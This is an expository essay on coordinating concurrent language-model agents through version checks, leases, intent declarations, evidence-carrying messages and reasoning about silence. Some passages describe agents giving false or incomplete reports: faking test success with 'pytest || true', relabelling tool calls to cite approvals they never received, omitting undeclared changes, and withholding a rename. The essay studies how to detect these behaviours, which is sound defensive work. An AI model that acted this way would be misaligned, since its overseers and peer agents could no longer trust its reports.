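Some conflicts still go undetected. If B's report is a new file, A can't have logged a version of it when searching for uses of `format_date`. If B then saves first, the server accepts A's deletion, and the report breaks. Khan lists such cases, known as phantoms, among those that S-Bus doesn't prevent. A store could catch this conflict by giving the list of files a version number too, but then every new file would force agents that had read the list to start again.

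The check also doesn't help if A never looks at B's work. Suppose B finishes its report first, and A then renames `customer_id` without searching for uses of it. Everything A read is up to date, so the server accepts the rename, and B's report breaks. The same thing would happen if the agents took turns. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a fault in the tasks rather than the timing, since their guarantee assumes that the agents would succeed in any order. A's instructions should have included a search for uses, or a test should have caught the broken report.

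The server also has no access to what an agent has in mind. In Khan's coding tasks, agents had fetched only 26.1% of the items they referred to in a step during that same step. Most of the rest came from earlier in the conversation. The log retains earlier fetches, and over a whole session it covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used, but a human reader judged about half of those claimed uses to be wrong. If an agent learns the field name from a peer's message and never opens the billing file, the server has no version to check.

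### Refusals, retries and the quality of the result

Khan tested the check by having four GPT-4o-mini agents plan a data pipeline together. Each wrote one part of the plan and read all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 with it on.

The zero confirms that the server worked as designed, since it refuses exactly these saves. The 590 is more informative because it suggests how quickly information goes out of date when agents work side by side. But Khan attributes the high rate to the design of the test, in which four agents kept changing parts they all read. He also didn't measure whether the outdated saves made the plans any worse.

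Where Khan did measure quality, he found no benefit from the check. In 600 trials in which each agent wrote its own item, a language model rated every result coherent, with or without the check. But Khan had not compared the model's ratings with those of human readers on that task, and since the model passed all 600 results, it may be too lenient to detect a difference.

In another test, four agents wrote to the same item, such as an investment plan. With the version check on, all 90 results contained contradictions, compared with 77 of 90 with it off. Without the check, agents overwrote each other, so fewer contributions were left to conflict. With it, an agent whose write was refused could try again until its own figure was in the text too, so a plan might include one agent's 65% share for equities and another's 60%. A version check can make an agent fetch the latest text before it writes,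 but the agent can still ignore that text.

Fresh information can even make agents less useful to each other. In a further test with one shared item, Khan had an agent keep working from an old copy while its saves carried the current version number, so the server couldn't detect the problem. The judge found faults in 29.1% of those runs, compared with 40.6% of runs where every agent read the latest text. Khan attributes this to agents proposing the same fixes when they read the same text. Similarly, Hasan and BusiReddyGari's philosophers reasoned alike and all reached for the same fork.

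Retries also take time. The pipeline agents had about 15 saves refused per trial, for 16 accepted. Refusals become more common as more agents write to the same item. If the server refuses each attempt with probability r, and attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

1 − r^K

With 16 agents writing to one item, Khan measured r at 0.856. At that rate, an agent that gives up after five attempts would succeed about 54% of the time. Khan prints 47%, which doesn't follow from his formula. The agent would need about 20 attempts to reach 95%, and probably more in practice, because real conflicts tend to come in bursts.

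A team can get this protection from existing software. Khan ran the same kind of workload on PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used databases, with adapters that passed on what each agent had read. In the test, the two databases and S-Bus produced 427,308 refusals in total and accepted no outdated saves.

### Repairing work instead of repeating it

A database transaction usually takes milliseconds, so repeating one takes little time. An agent may spend minutes on a task, and Lyu and colleagues point out that it also reads widely, for instance by searching a whole repository. The more it reads, the more likely it is that something it read will change before it finishes, though the change may be irrelevant to its task.

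In one example, two agents were working on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that runs many services. A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty program and replace the program. A release agent had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the release agent copied the service before the repair agent had fixed it. The trial copy therefore ran the faulty program, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release, and both agents reported success. The repair agent's final check listed the new copy, but the agent decided the copy was outside its task.

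CoAgent tries to avoid both this outcome and having to start again. Before the agents begin, it fixes the order in which their work should appear to have happened. The agents work at the same time, and their changes take effect immediately. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's next prompt. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected part of its work. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the one that should have come second and reapplies it if necessary. To undo a change, it uses a reversal that the tool prepared in advance.

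Notices go in one direction only, because two agents that notified each other of changes might never finish. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, while another has to set y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's changes, every update would send the other agent back to work.

A notice is a message that the software produces automatically when it carries out a change, so a peer can't forget it or leave it out. B gets the early warning it would want from A without relying on A's judgement about what to report.

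Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each and agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives the time for one run of the Kubernetes example and the average speed over all ten pairs.

| Method | Kubernetes example | Average speed (one at a time = 1) | Main drawback over the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | 1 | No time saved |
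| No coordination | 31.8 seconds, wrong result | About 1.5 | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | 1.4 | Agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

In the Kubernetes example, optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of the release agent's work. The agent had read the state of the whole cluster at the start, so each of the three repairs invalidated its work. Under CoAgent, the agent received a notice when one of the repairs changed the service it had copied, and it corrected the trial copy with one command.

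Lyu and colleagues wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the table compares how the methods handle conflicts but gives little evidence of how often conflicts occur. Where agents rarely touch the same things, plain optimistic control would seldom have to restart an agent, and its simplicity would matter more. CoAgent's guarantee depends on the agents understanding their notices, which they failed to do in five of 100 trials. Agents also have to make every change through registered tools, because CoAgent can't track changes made any other way.

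Some actions, such as payments, can't be undone. The case for announcing intentions used the example of two agents that each see an unpaid invoice and pay it. Optimistic control alone doesn't prevent this, because an agent can't make a payment in a private copy. CoAgent blocks an irreversible action until every agent earlier in the order has finished. If one of them has paid the invoice, and the payment tool declares that it changes the invoice, the waiting agent receives a notice before it can pay it too. However, the agent has to wait for all the earlier agents, including those whose work has nothing to do with the invoice.

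## The case for binding declarations to recorded state

B can learn about a change from a message before anyone makes it, but can see it in the billing file only afterward. The third position is meant to combine the benefits of both. Agents still declare what they plan to do, but they record each declaration where others can read it, and it expires after a set time. Software compares the declaration with what the agent does, so B relies on that comparison rather than on A's word.

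### From beliefs to commitments

In the 1990s, researchers tried to give agents from different makers a common language. One candidate was Arcol, from France Télécom, which became the basis of a proposed international standard. Arcol defined its messages by the sender's mental state. An agent could inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact and had grounds to think the other agent did not.

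Under this definition, A may tell B that the field is called `customer_id` only if A believes it, but B can't see what A believes. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) formalized the problem as whether an independent observer could determine that a program conforms to a language's definitions. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* notes that several researchers concluded this is impossible in general if the definitions refer to mental states. Even reading A's source code would not show whether A complied, because most programs have no part that anyone could identify as their beliefs. In practice, other agents would have to trust the designer's claim that it did.

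The definition also ruled out some useful messages. After a negotiation, A might want to repeat the agreed field name to put it on record. B already knows the name, so A could not inform B of it under Arcol.

Critics proposed defining a message by the commitment it creates. A commitment is a recorded promise that others can observe being kept or broken. At an auction, the winning bidder owes the price whether or not they meant to pay, and the auction house can easily tell whether the money arrived. A commitment can also have conditions and a time limit, as when a seller promises to honour a quoted price if the buyer accepts within a week.

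In the running example, A could commit to keeping every field name in the billing file until six o'clock. A tool could list the names when A makes the promise and check the file against that list at each save. If `customer_id` disappears at four, A has broken its promise. Nobody has to find out whether A planned this all along. *When Agents Lie* could establish that kind of intent only by having its agents write down private plans.

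But A made no such promise. It said it would change the billing file for the new tax, and it did. Checking promises catches broken ones but not omissions. Catching omissions requires a stricter rule, that an agent may do only what it has declared. If A leaves a change out of its declaration, it has no permission to make that change.

### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) devised the mechanism for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation that fetches a program might get a ten-second lease, during which it can run its copy without checking with the server for changes. Anyone who wants to install a new version in that time needs the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or the network is down, the server installs the new version once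 the lease runs out.

That lease protects a reader from changes. More often, agents that edit the same files need a lease that gives one of them the sole right to write. Agent A would take such a lease on the billing file and renew it while working.

With the lease, B knows how to interpret A's silence. Until the term ends, B treats the file as A's, even if it hears nothing. If A hasn't renewed the lease by then, its claim expires, whether A crashed, lost its connection or forgot. Cohen and Levesque's duty to report a dropped goal, by contrast, would let B take continued silence as a sign that A was still pursuing the goal.

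B needs only a clock to work this out, but the clocks have to agree reasonably well. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis, the holder can safely use a lease for

t_c = max(0, t_s − d − ε)

where t_s is the term the server granted, d is the time the lease took to reach the holder, and ε is an allowance for differences between clocks. If A gets a ten-minute lease that took one second to arrive, and the clocks may differ by two seconds, A should stop writing after 597 seconds. If A's clock runs fast, it gives up the file early and wastes a little time. If its clock runs slow, A may still be writing after the server has given the file to B.

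Even with a perfect clock, an agent can stall between checking its lease and writing, and then write after the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, gives the example of a program that takes a lease, reads a file, changes it and writes it back. If the program pauses until the lease has expired and then writes, it can corrupt the file, even when the service that grants the leases works perfectly. Garbage collection, which can halt a program to free up memory, can cause such a pause. In a language-model agent, a slow reply from the model could have the same effect.

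Fencing tokens prevent an agent with an expired lease from overwriting a newer leaseholder's writes. Each new lease comes with a higher number, and the store rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received.

| Time | Event | Highest token at the store |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A takes a ten-minute lease on the billing file and presents token 7 | 7 |
| 10:04 | A's model stops responding, so A sends no edits or renewals | 7 |
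| 10:10 | The lease lapses | 7 |
| 10:11 | B takes a new lease and presents token 8 | 8 |
| 10:13 | B saves its edit | 8 |
| 10:15 | A's model responds, and A tries to save with token 7. The store refuses | 8 |

A may not know at 10:15 that its lease has lapsed, but this does no harm because the store checks its token. Hazelcast, which makes software for storing data across many computers, describes the same sequence in its documentation, with each holder presenting its token as soon as it gets the lock. If B waited until its first save to present token 8, the store would still accept a write from A at 10:12. The protection also requires the store to validate each token itself, as the storage does in a small demonstration that comes with etcd, a program that distributed systems use to hold shared records.

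The length of a lease is a compromise. Gray and Cheriton estimated that, when clients did not share files, ten-second leases would cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases. But an agent that thinks for minutes between writes would keep losing a ten-second lease, and with a one-hour lease, B might wait most of an hour after A crashed. A separate program could renew A's lease automatically, but it might go on renewing the lease after A had got stuck.

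A lease also controls who may write but doesn't limit what they write. If A stays responsive and holds token 7, it can rename `customer_id` and the store will accept the change.

### Announcing a change to a coordinator

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, describe a protocol for agents with different principals, where nobody has authority over all of them. The agents connect to a coordinator, a program that keeps the record and puts everyone's changes in a single order. A change goes through these steps:

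1. A announces an intent, which gives its objective, the files it will touch, its priority and a time at which the intent expires.
2. The coordinator compares those files with the files in every other active intent. If any overlap, it sends the agents a conflict report.
3. Each agent accepts or disputes the report and can give reasons. If they disagree, one of them can refer the conflict to an arbiter, which may be a person. If no decision comes in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files.
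4. A submits its change with a hash of each affected file before and after. A hash is a short code computed from the contents, which in practice differs if the contents differ.
5. If the "before" hash doesn't match the current file, the coordinator refuses the change, and A has to redo it on the new version.

Agents also send regular signals to show they are still running. If A's signals stop, the coordinator suspends A's intents, and another agent can take them over with approval.

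The settings determine how far an announcement binds A. The stricter profile requires agents to announce an intent before they change anything, while the basic one only recommends it. A group can also let agents change the files first and notify the coordinator afterwards. The coordinator then learns of some conflicts only after the damage is done, and someone has to repair it.

Qian and colleagues demonstrated the protocol in seven scenarios. In one, two agents running on Claude worked on a small web application. One planned to fix a security bug in the handling of expired logins, and the other planned to remove duplicated login code. Their intents overlapped on two files. Asked separately, both agents said that the security fix should go first. The second agent then tried to save work based on the old files, was refused, and redid the work. The steps therefore worked as designed with real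 language models at least once, but the scenario doesn't show how often two agents would agree so readily.

In another scenario, three agents reviewed a change that affected three parts of a program. The review took 27.4 seconds with MPAC and 131.8 seconds without it. But each method was run only once, and without MPAC the agents worked one after another, with a person passing information between them. Much of the gain would come from letting the agents work at the same time, with or without a protocol. Qian and colleagues did not run three agents in parallel without MPAC, and they measured time rather than the quality of the reviews.

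MPAC would probably miss the rename. A announces the billing file and B announces the report, so the coordinator finds no overlap. B's save also passes, because the hashes, like the simpler kind of version check, cover only the files an agent changes. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of files can't show that a change to a function will affect all the code that calls it. MPAC does catch a false claim about which version of a file A worked from, since the hash won't match.

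*CoAct* (2026) requires a team of agents to agree on any action that changes their shared environment before anyone carries it out. Agents can still search or calculate on their own and post short messages to a shared memory. In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct teams did better than a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and agents that exchanged unstructured messages. Adding agents or using a stronger model did not always help. Most of these tasks mainly involve finding things out, so the gains probably come more from the shared messages than from choosing actions jointly.

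Joint selection makes it hard to leave out an action altogether, because the team has to choose it first. But the team may not know everything the action involves. It could select "update the billing file for the new tax" without learning that A also means to rename a field.

### Refusing undeclared changes

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) goes further and blocks changes that an agent has not declared. Before A starts work, it submits a change intent tied to an exact version of the repository. The intent lists each operation A plans, such as reading, writing or deleting, and the file, part of a file or function it applies to. A marks each operation as committed if A expects to need it, or contingent if A only might need it.

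A program with fixed rules compares A's intent with those of the other active agents. It then lets A proceed, makes it wait or tells it to plan again. Committed writes are reserved for A from the start, whereas contingent ones stay open to others. When A first attempts a contingent write, the program compares it with whatever the other agents have reserved by then, and either grants or refuses it. In slightly simplified notation, A may make a change m only if

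Covers(O_c, m), or Promotable(O_q, m) and Admit(I′ | Γ)

Here O_c is the set of committed operations and O_q the set of contingent ones. I′ is A's intent with m moved into the committed part, and Γ is the set of all active intents. All changes go through a broker, a program that edits files on the agents' behalf, so it can refuse an undeclared change, which meets neither condition. Leases and fencing tokens stop an agent from writing under a claim it has lost.

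The broker therefore catches an omission when the agent tries to do something it didn't declare. If A declares only the billing file and then tries to edit the payments file, the broker blocks the edit without B having to read or suspect anything.

The rename is harder to catch because it happens inside a file that A did declare. If A has permission to write anywhere in the billing file, it can rename the field. B's own declaration could protect it. If B declares that its report depends on the billing file, A's change makes B's intent stale, and the system stops trusting B's work until B updates its intent and the program approves it again. This only works if B knows about the dependency and declares it.

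The rule also gives agents a reason to declare too much, because an agent that lists too little may get stuck halfway. But if it lists everything it might need, it can keep others waiting for files it never touches. Nikolaev ran into both problems when he tested the system on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the declarations and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. He ran each pair once per method.

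| Method | Pairs that passed | Pairs that had to work in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work without coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, with all declared writes reserved from the start | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, with contingent writes reserved when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always in sequence | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When Claim Plane reserved every declared write from the start, the declarations were so broad that no pair could work in parallel. Half the pairs could when it did not reserve contingent writes at the start. It later granted seven contingent writes and blocked two undeclared ones, stopping the agents that attempted them.

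These results can't show which method is best. The second and fourth methods both made every pair work in sequence, yet their results differ by two pairs. The declarations may have helped in some other way, or the difference may be chance, and six pairs are too few to tell. The agents also got help from the benchmark's reference solutions, which showed them where in the code to look. Nikolaev presents the test only as a check that the mechanism works and plans a study of 30 pairs with three runs each.

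The two blocked writes show the broker catching omissions in practice. The omissions probably happened because the planning model failed to foresee an edit, not because anyone tried to hide it, but the broker would have refused the write either way. The broker can only block undeclared writes if agents have no other way to change the files. If an agent can write to the disk directly, the system has to look for undeclared changes afterwards.

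### Messages that carry evidence

Agents also report work they have already done, and others act on those reports. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents find each other, exchange messages and manage long tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes it, and version 1.0 lets the card's owner sign it. According to *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gives the recipient an independent way to check what a sender says it did.

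A signature on an agent's card shows who issued the card, but not that the agent can do what the card advertises. Similarly, an agent's report that a task is complete doesn't show that the agent completed it. Securing the connection doesn't help, because it only confirms who sent a message, and an agent can sign a false one.

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, attaches evidence to each claim. A's tool calls go through a signer, a service outside A's control that records each call in a log nobody can alter unnoticed. For important calls, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result itself. If A tells B that the billing tests passed, A can include the relevant records with proof that they are in the log.

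The proof uses a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains, which the signer signs. To prove that a record belongs to a log of n records, A supplies at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ other hashes, or ten for a log of 1,000 records. B combines them with the record's hash and compares the result with the signed hash, without contacting anyone.

B gets one of three results for each claim:

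- A claim is proven if the log contains a record, written by someone other than A, that establishes exactly what A claims.
- It is unproven if A sends no evidence or only its own report, or if the evidence shows less than the claim.
- It is failed if the evidence is forged or doesn't support the claim, or if the claim breaks the protocol's rules.

So far, agents can make only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a network address, or that it wrote a file with particular contents. Even these need careful definitions. The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so PCM doesn't accept it as a test. Agents also name their own tool calls, so an agent could label a harmless file read `refund-81-approved`, ask a person to approve it, and later cite that approval to justify a refund. PCM therefore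 links each approval to a record of what the person was actually asked to approve.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real tool runs, including 712 lies of 16 kinds. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. A recipient using plain A2A accepted all 712 because Ghosh modelled it as checking nothing. AP2, which handles payments by agents, did best of the existing protocols he modelled, but it accepted 504. He built these models from the protocols' specifications rather than running their software.

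Ghosh created most of the lies by editing messages, rather than collecting false reports that language models produced while working. They show which kinds of lie PCM stops, but not how often it would be needed. PCM accepted ten lies, all of which relied on genuine evidence that had gone out of date. For example, a sender cited a passing test run after someone had changed the code and the tests had started to fail. The dataset contained no other lies of this kind, so PCM's overall error rate of 1.4% depends on how many Ghosh included. B could refuse evidence above a certain age or, for a file, compare the claimed contents with the file itself.

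Of 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. The rejected senders had reached a network address that returned "not found", which the log recorded as a failure. Checking a message took about a millisecond, but the sender had to wait about a second for the log to produce its proof. B also has to trust the signer, because anyone who takes control of it can produce evidence for any claim.

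PCM can catch a false claim but not an omission, because the sender chooses which records to include and can't prove that nothing else happened. A could send a proven claim that the billing tests passed and never mention the rename. Ghosh has designed an extension in which a message would include every record from the claimed event up to signing. If the tests failed again after the pass that A cited, B would see it. But A would still choose which claims to make, and none of the four kinds of claim covers field names.

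## When silence can be relied on

Even if A can prove every claim it makes, B still has to decide what to infer from A's silence. Computer scientists have worked out when B can safely treat silence as "nothing to report" if A is honest but may crash. Economists have asked the same question about senders who would rather withhold information.

### Silence before a deadline

In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known time and the agents share a clock. Leslie Lamport's *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (1984) presents a method for such systems that has processes act by the clock. In a later note on the paper, Lamport wrote that the work came from realizing that, with synchronized clocks, the absence of a message can carry information. He suggested thinking of an unsent message as a null message.

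If agent A must report any renamed field at once and messages take at most a minute to arrive, agent B can treat a minute without a message after A finishes its change as confirmation that no field was renamed.

The rule saves messages if renames are rare. If A renames a field in one change out of ten, it sends one message instead of the ten it would send if it reported every change. A designer could also reverse the rule, so that A writes only when the names have not changed, but A would then send nine messages.

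The rule fails if A can crash, because B would hear nothing in that case either.

### When at most one agent can crash

Goren and Moses get round this problem by relying on the silence of several agents. Suppose at most f agents can crash, and each of f + 1 agents must write to B by a deadline unless it knows that no names have changed. If none of them writes, B can infer that no names have changed, because at least one of the f + 1 must still be working and would have written if it hadn't known this.

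With f = 1, two agents are enough. Let R be an agent that reviews A's work:

1. At noon, A finishes its change. If it hasn't renamed anything, it sends R a confirmation, which arrives by 12:01.
2. At 12:01, A writes to B if it has renamed a field. R writes to B unless it has received A's confirmation.
3. If B has heard from neither by 12:02, it concludes that the names are unchanged.

| What happened | A writes to B | R writes to B | What B does |
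|---|---|---|---|
| No rename, no crash | No | No | Keeps `customer_id`, correctly |
| Rename, no crash | Yes | Yes | Rereads the file |
| Rename, then A crashes before writing | No | Yes | Rereads the file |
| Rename, and R crashes | Yes | No | Rereads the file |
| No rename, but A crashes before confirming | No | Yes | Rereads the file needlessly |
| Rename, and both crash | No | No | Keeps `customer_id`, wrongly |

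The assumption that at most one agent crashes rules out the last row. But that assumption could fail if A and R run on the same model from the same provider, because one outage could stop both. B would then be wrong and have no other warning.

Goren and Moses prove that if B learns a fact about A without any chain of messages from A, and nobody has crashed, then at least f + 1 agents, including A, must already have known it. They call this group a silent choir. With a smaller group, everyone who knew about the rename could have crashed before passing it on, and B would have heard the same thing it hears when there is no rename. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* adds that informing enough agents isn't sufficient, because those agents must also have been required to send a message if the news had been bad.

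The benefit grows with the size of the group. Goren and Moses apply the method to atomic commitment, in which a group carries out a joint action only if every member votes for it. Suppose there are ten agents, of which at most one can crash. Nine send their yes votes to the tenth, which then sends one of them a message that all the votes are in. In the third round, either of these two agents raises the alarm if it didn't receive a message it should have. If no alarm comes, all the agents go ahead. This takes ten messages and three rounds. An earlier method with the same number of messages took 12 rounds, and any method that didn't use silence would need at least 18 messages. But if something goes wrong, the agents have to exchange error messages and possibly vote again, so the saving depends on problems being rare.

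A crashed agent only stops, but a Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including lying or staying silent when it should speak. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (Goren and Moses, 2019) gives a protocol in which agents that vote no alert everyone and agents that vote yes send nothing. An agent that hears nothing can infer that every correctly working agent voted yes, but it can infer nothing about the Byzantine ones.

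That restriction matters for the rename, which only A knows about at first. If A sends R a false confirmation, R stays silent and B draws the wrong conclusion, even though only A misbehaved. R would be a better safeguard if it had to read the billing file and write to B unless it had seen for itself that the names matched.

### When a message may still be on its way

In an asynchronous system, a message can take any amount of time to arrive. A warning from A might still be in transit at 12:02, or a day later, and B can't tell whether A sent one. *Null Messages* cites a classic result that information in such systems can travel only along chains of actual messages.

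Teams of language-model agents often can't count on a reply arriving by a fixed time. A call to a model can take seconds, or much longer when the provider is overloaded, and a recipient may finish its work before it opens its messages. A designer can set a deadline, but if messages sometimes miss it, an agent that treats another's silence as an answer is guessing. A lease avoids the guess by ending the silent agent's claim at a set time, whatever the reason for the silence.

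Acknowledgements help less than one might expect. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a well-known puzzle about two generals camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. He doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack until he gets an acknowledgement. The second general sends one, but he knows that the first won't attack without it, so he now needs to hear that it arrived. Each further acknowledgement needs another in the same way.

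No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some plan worked, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other must attack even if the message is lost. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. If the plan needs no messages, the second general attacks without having heard of it, which the puzzle rules out.

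What the generals lack is common knowledge, which is what joint-intention theorists call mutual belief, but with the added requirement that the belief be true. Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge requires every level:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Each message that arrives adds at most one level, so the generals never reach all the levels that common knowledge requires. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost or take arbitrarily long, agents can't gain common knowledge by communicating. The generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will, though they can make this very likely, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through.

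Reliable delivery alone does not guarantee common knowledge. Suppose both agents know that a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second. After one second, the sender knows that the recipient has it. But the recipient can't tell which of the two delays occurred, so each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, and the agents never reach common knowledge. If the message states when the sender sent it, and both agents read the same clock, they have common knowledge one second after that time. Real clocks never agree perfectly, so Halpern and Moses define a weaker state, in which everyone learns the fact within a short interval of each other. This is enough for many purposes.

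For its report, B needs only the first level. It has to know the field's name, which it can learn from one message or one look at the file. The higher levels matter when A and B must switch to `account_id` at the same moment because the shop would break if only one of them switched. They can avoid that problem by putting both edits into a single change to the repository.

Higher levels also affect what B can infer when A doesn't object. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two children, Alice and Bob, who both have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known he was the muddy one. Since he couldn't tell, she must be muddy too.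 She can only work this out because she knows Bob heard the announcement. If their father had told each of them privately, she would have learned nothing from Bob's answer.

Suppose agent B tells agent A that its report will use `customer_id`, and A doesn't object. B can learn something from A's silence if it knows that A read the message, but very little if A may never have heard of the report.

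Shared state can remove the distinction between levels of knowledge, such as knowing something and knowing that others know it. Halpern and Moses observe that if every agent knows exactly what is in a common memory, then whatever one agent knows is common knowledge. An agent that copies a file and works on the copy for ten minutes no longer meets this condition, because it knows only what is in its copy.

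### Conclusions that a late message can overturn

B can sometimes act safely even if it has missed messages. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two tasks for a group of machines that each hold part of the facts. In deadlock detection, the machines look for a circle of programs, each waiting for the next. Once a machine has found one, no later message can show that the circle doesn't exist, so the machine can report the deadlock immediately. In garbage collection, the machines look for stored objects to delete because no program can reach them any more. A machine that has found no path to an object still can't safely delete it, because a path may run through a machine whose information it hasn't received yet.

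A program is monotonic if additional input never makes it withdraw a conclusion. In symbols, for any sets of facts S and T,

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

where P(S) is the set of conclusions that the program draws from S. The CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity") holds that a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means more than passing facts around. It is the extra step by which a machine makes sure that it has heard everything there is to hear.

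Suppose A wants to remove `customer_id` and searches for code that uses it. If A finds that version 3 of the report uses `customer_id`, no later message can overturn that finding. But one message from an agent that A hadn't heard from could disprove the conclusion that nothing uses `customer_id`. A later message could also disprove B's belief that A has not renamed anything, or any other conclusion that an agent draws from silence.

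Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, notes that the original proof covered only a particular kind of database query, though people invoked the theorem far more widely. He proves a general version and illustrates it with an election. Three voters are choosing between candidates a and b, and each candidate has one vote so far. An official can announce "no winner so far" without coordination, since the announcement is compatible with whatever the third voter does. Before the official can announce "no winner" as the final result, someone has to close the polls. Hellerstein calls this a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out outcomes that were still possible.

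Agent B can always record that it has heard of no renames so far. But it can treat the names as settled only if something rules out further changes. For example, agent A could promise not to change them before six o'clock, or the repository could block such changes.

Sometimes a designer can provide a complete list of the messages to expect, so that an agent doesn't have to infer from silence that nothing more is coming. In Hellerstein and Alvaro's example of an online shop, several servers keep copies of a customer's basket and receive the customer's additions and removals in different orders. The servers store additions and removals as two sets that only grow, so all copies end up the same without coordination. Checkout is harder because a server that processes it too early will miss items. To prevent this, the customer's browser sends a list of every update it made before checkout, and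 each server waits until it has them all.

A could likewise end its work with a numbered list of its messages. B could then check whether it had received them all, rather than guess from silence. But the list only protects against lost or late messages. If A never wrote a message about the rename, B couldn't tell that from the list.

The theorem also has exceptions. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) finds that some conclusions that look non-monotonic need no coordination if a machine has enough information to tell that a fact doesn't exist. For example, if A knows that all code that uses billing fields is in one folder, and A is the only agent that can write there, it can search the folder and trust the result if it finds nothing. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) finds that the "only if" half of the theorem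 fails for machines that work in synchronized rounds and broadcast to each other. This fits with Goren and Moses's results. When messages arrive by set deadlines, an agent can be sure at the end of a round that it has heard everything.

*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applied the theorem to teams of language-model agents. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each did ten business tasks with and without an orchestrator, an agent that planned the work, passed on results and reconciled conflicts. Without the orchestrator, 90–100% of runs produced valid results on the four purely monotonic tasks, such as a security audit, but none did on the four non-monotonic tasks, such as dividing a budget. Coordination largely fixed these failures but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens.

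The agents without an orchestrator saw only their own part of the task, and the system joined their results together. Agents that can't see each other's claims on a budget have little chance of staying within it, so the design nearly guaranteed the zeros. The experiment also doesn't show whether messages or a shared budget sheet would have worked better, since these agents had neither. Ju's work is more useful for showing which tasks need coordination. Of the 65 business processes Ju classified, 17 needed it, and all 17 involved dividing up something limited, such as money, staff or stock. The classification depends on how one describes a task. When Ju described ten processes in another reasonable way, three changed category.

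Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026) uses the theorem to explain why a shared notebook helped agents plan trips in an earlier study. The agents could add entries but not change them, so they had nothing to retract. The notebook reduced invented details by 18%. But a monotonic notebook doesn't make the agents' conclusions monotonic. An agent can rely on an entry that says "hotel booked", but if it finds no such entry and books a hotel, it may end up with two bookings.

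### When the sender would rather not say

So far, the agents have stayed silent because of a rule, a crash or a delay. But if A's principal wants the change approved by evening, A may have a reason to keep quiet about the rename. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under certain conditions a sender with such a motive can't hide anything, because a sceptical receiver will assume the worst from silence.

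Suppose a sender has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can show the number to a receiver or stay silent, but it can't lie. The receiver tries to guess the number, and the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If all senders stayed silent, the receiver would guess the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their numbers.
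2. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, so the receiver guesses 2. Now senders with a 3 do better to show it.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, and the receiver guesses 1.5. Senders with a 2 therefore show it.
4. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to speak, so the receiver takes silence to mean 1.

Economists call this unravelling. The receiver ends up knowing every number, although no rule required anyone to disclose.

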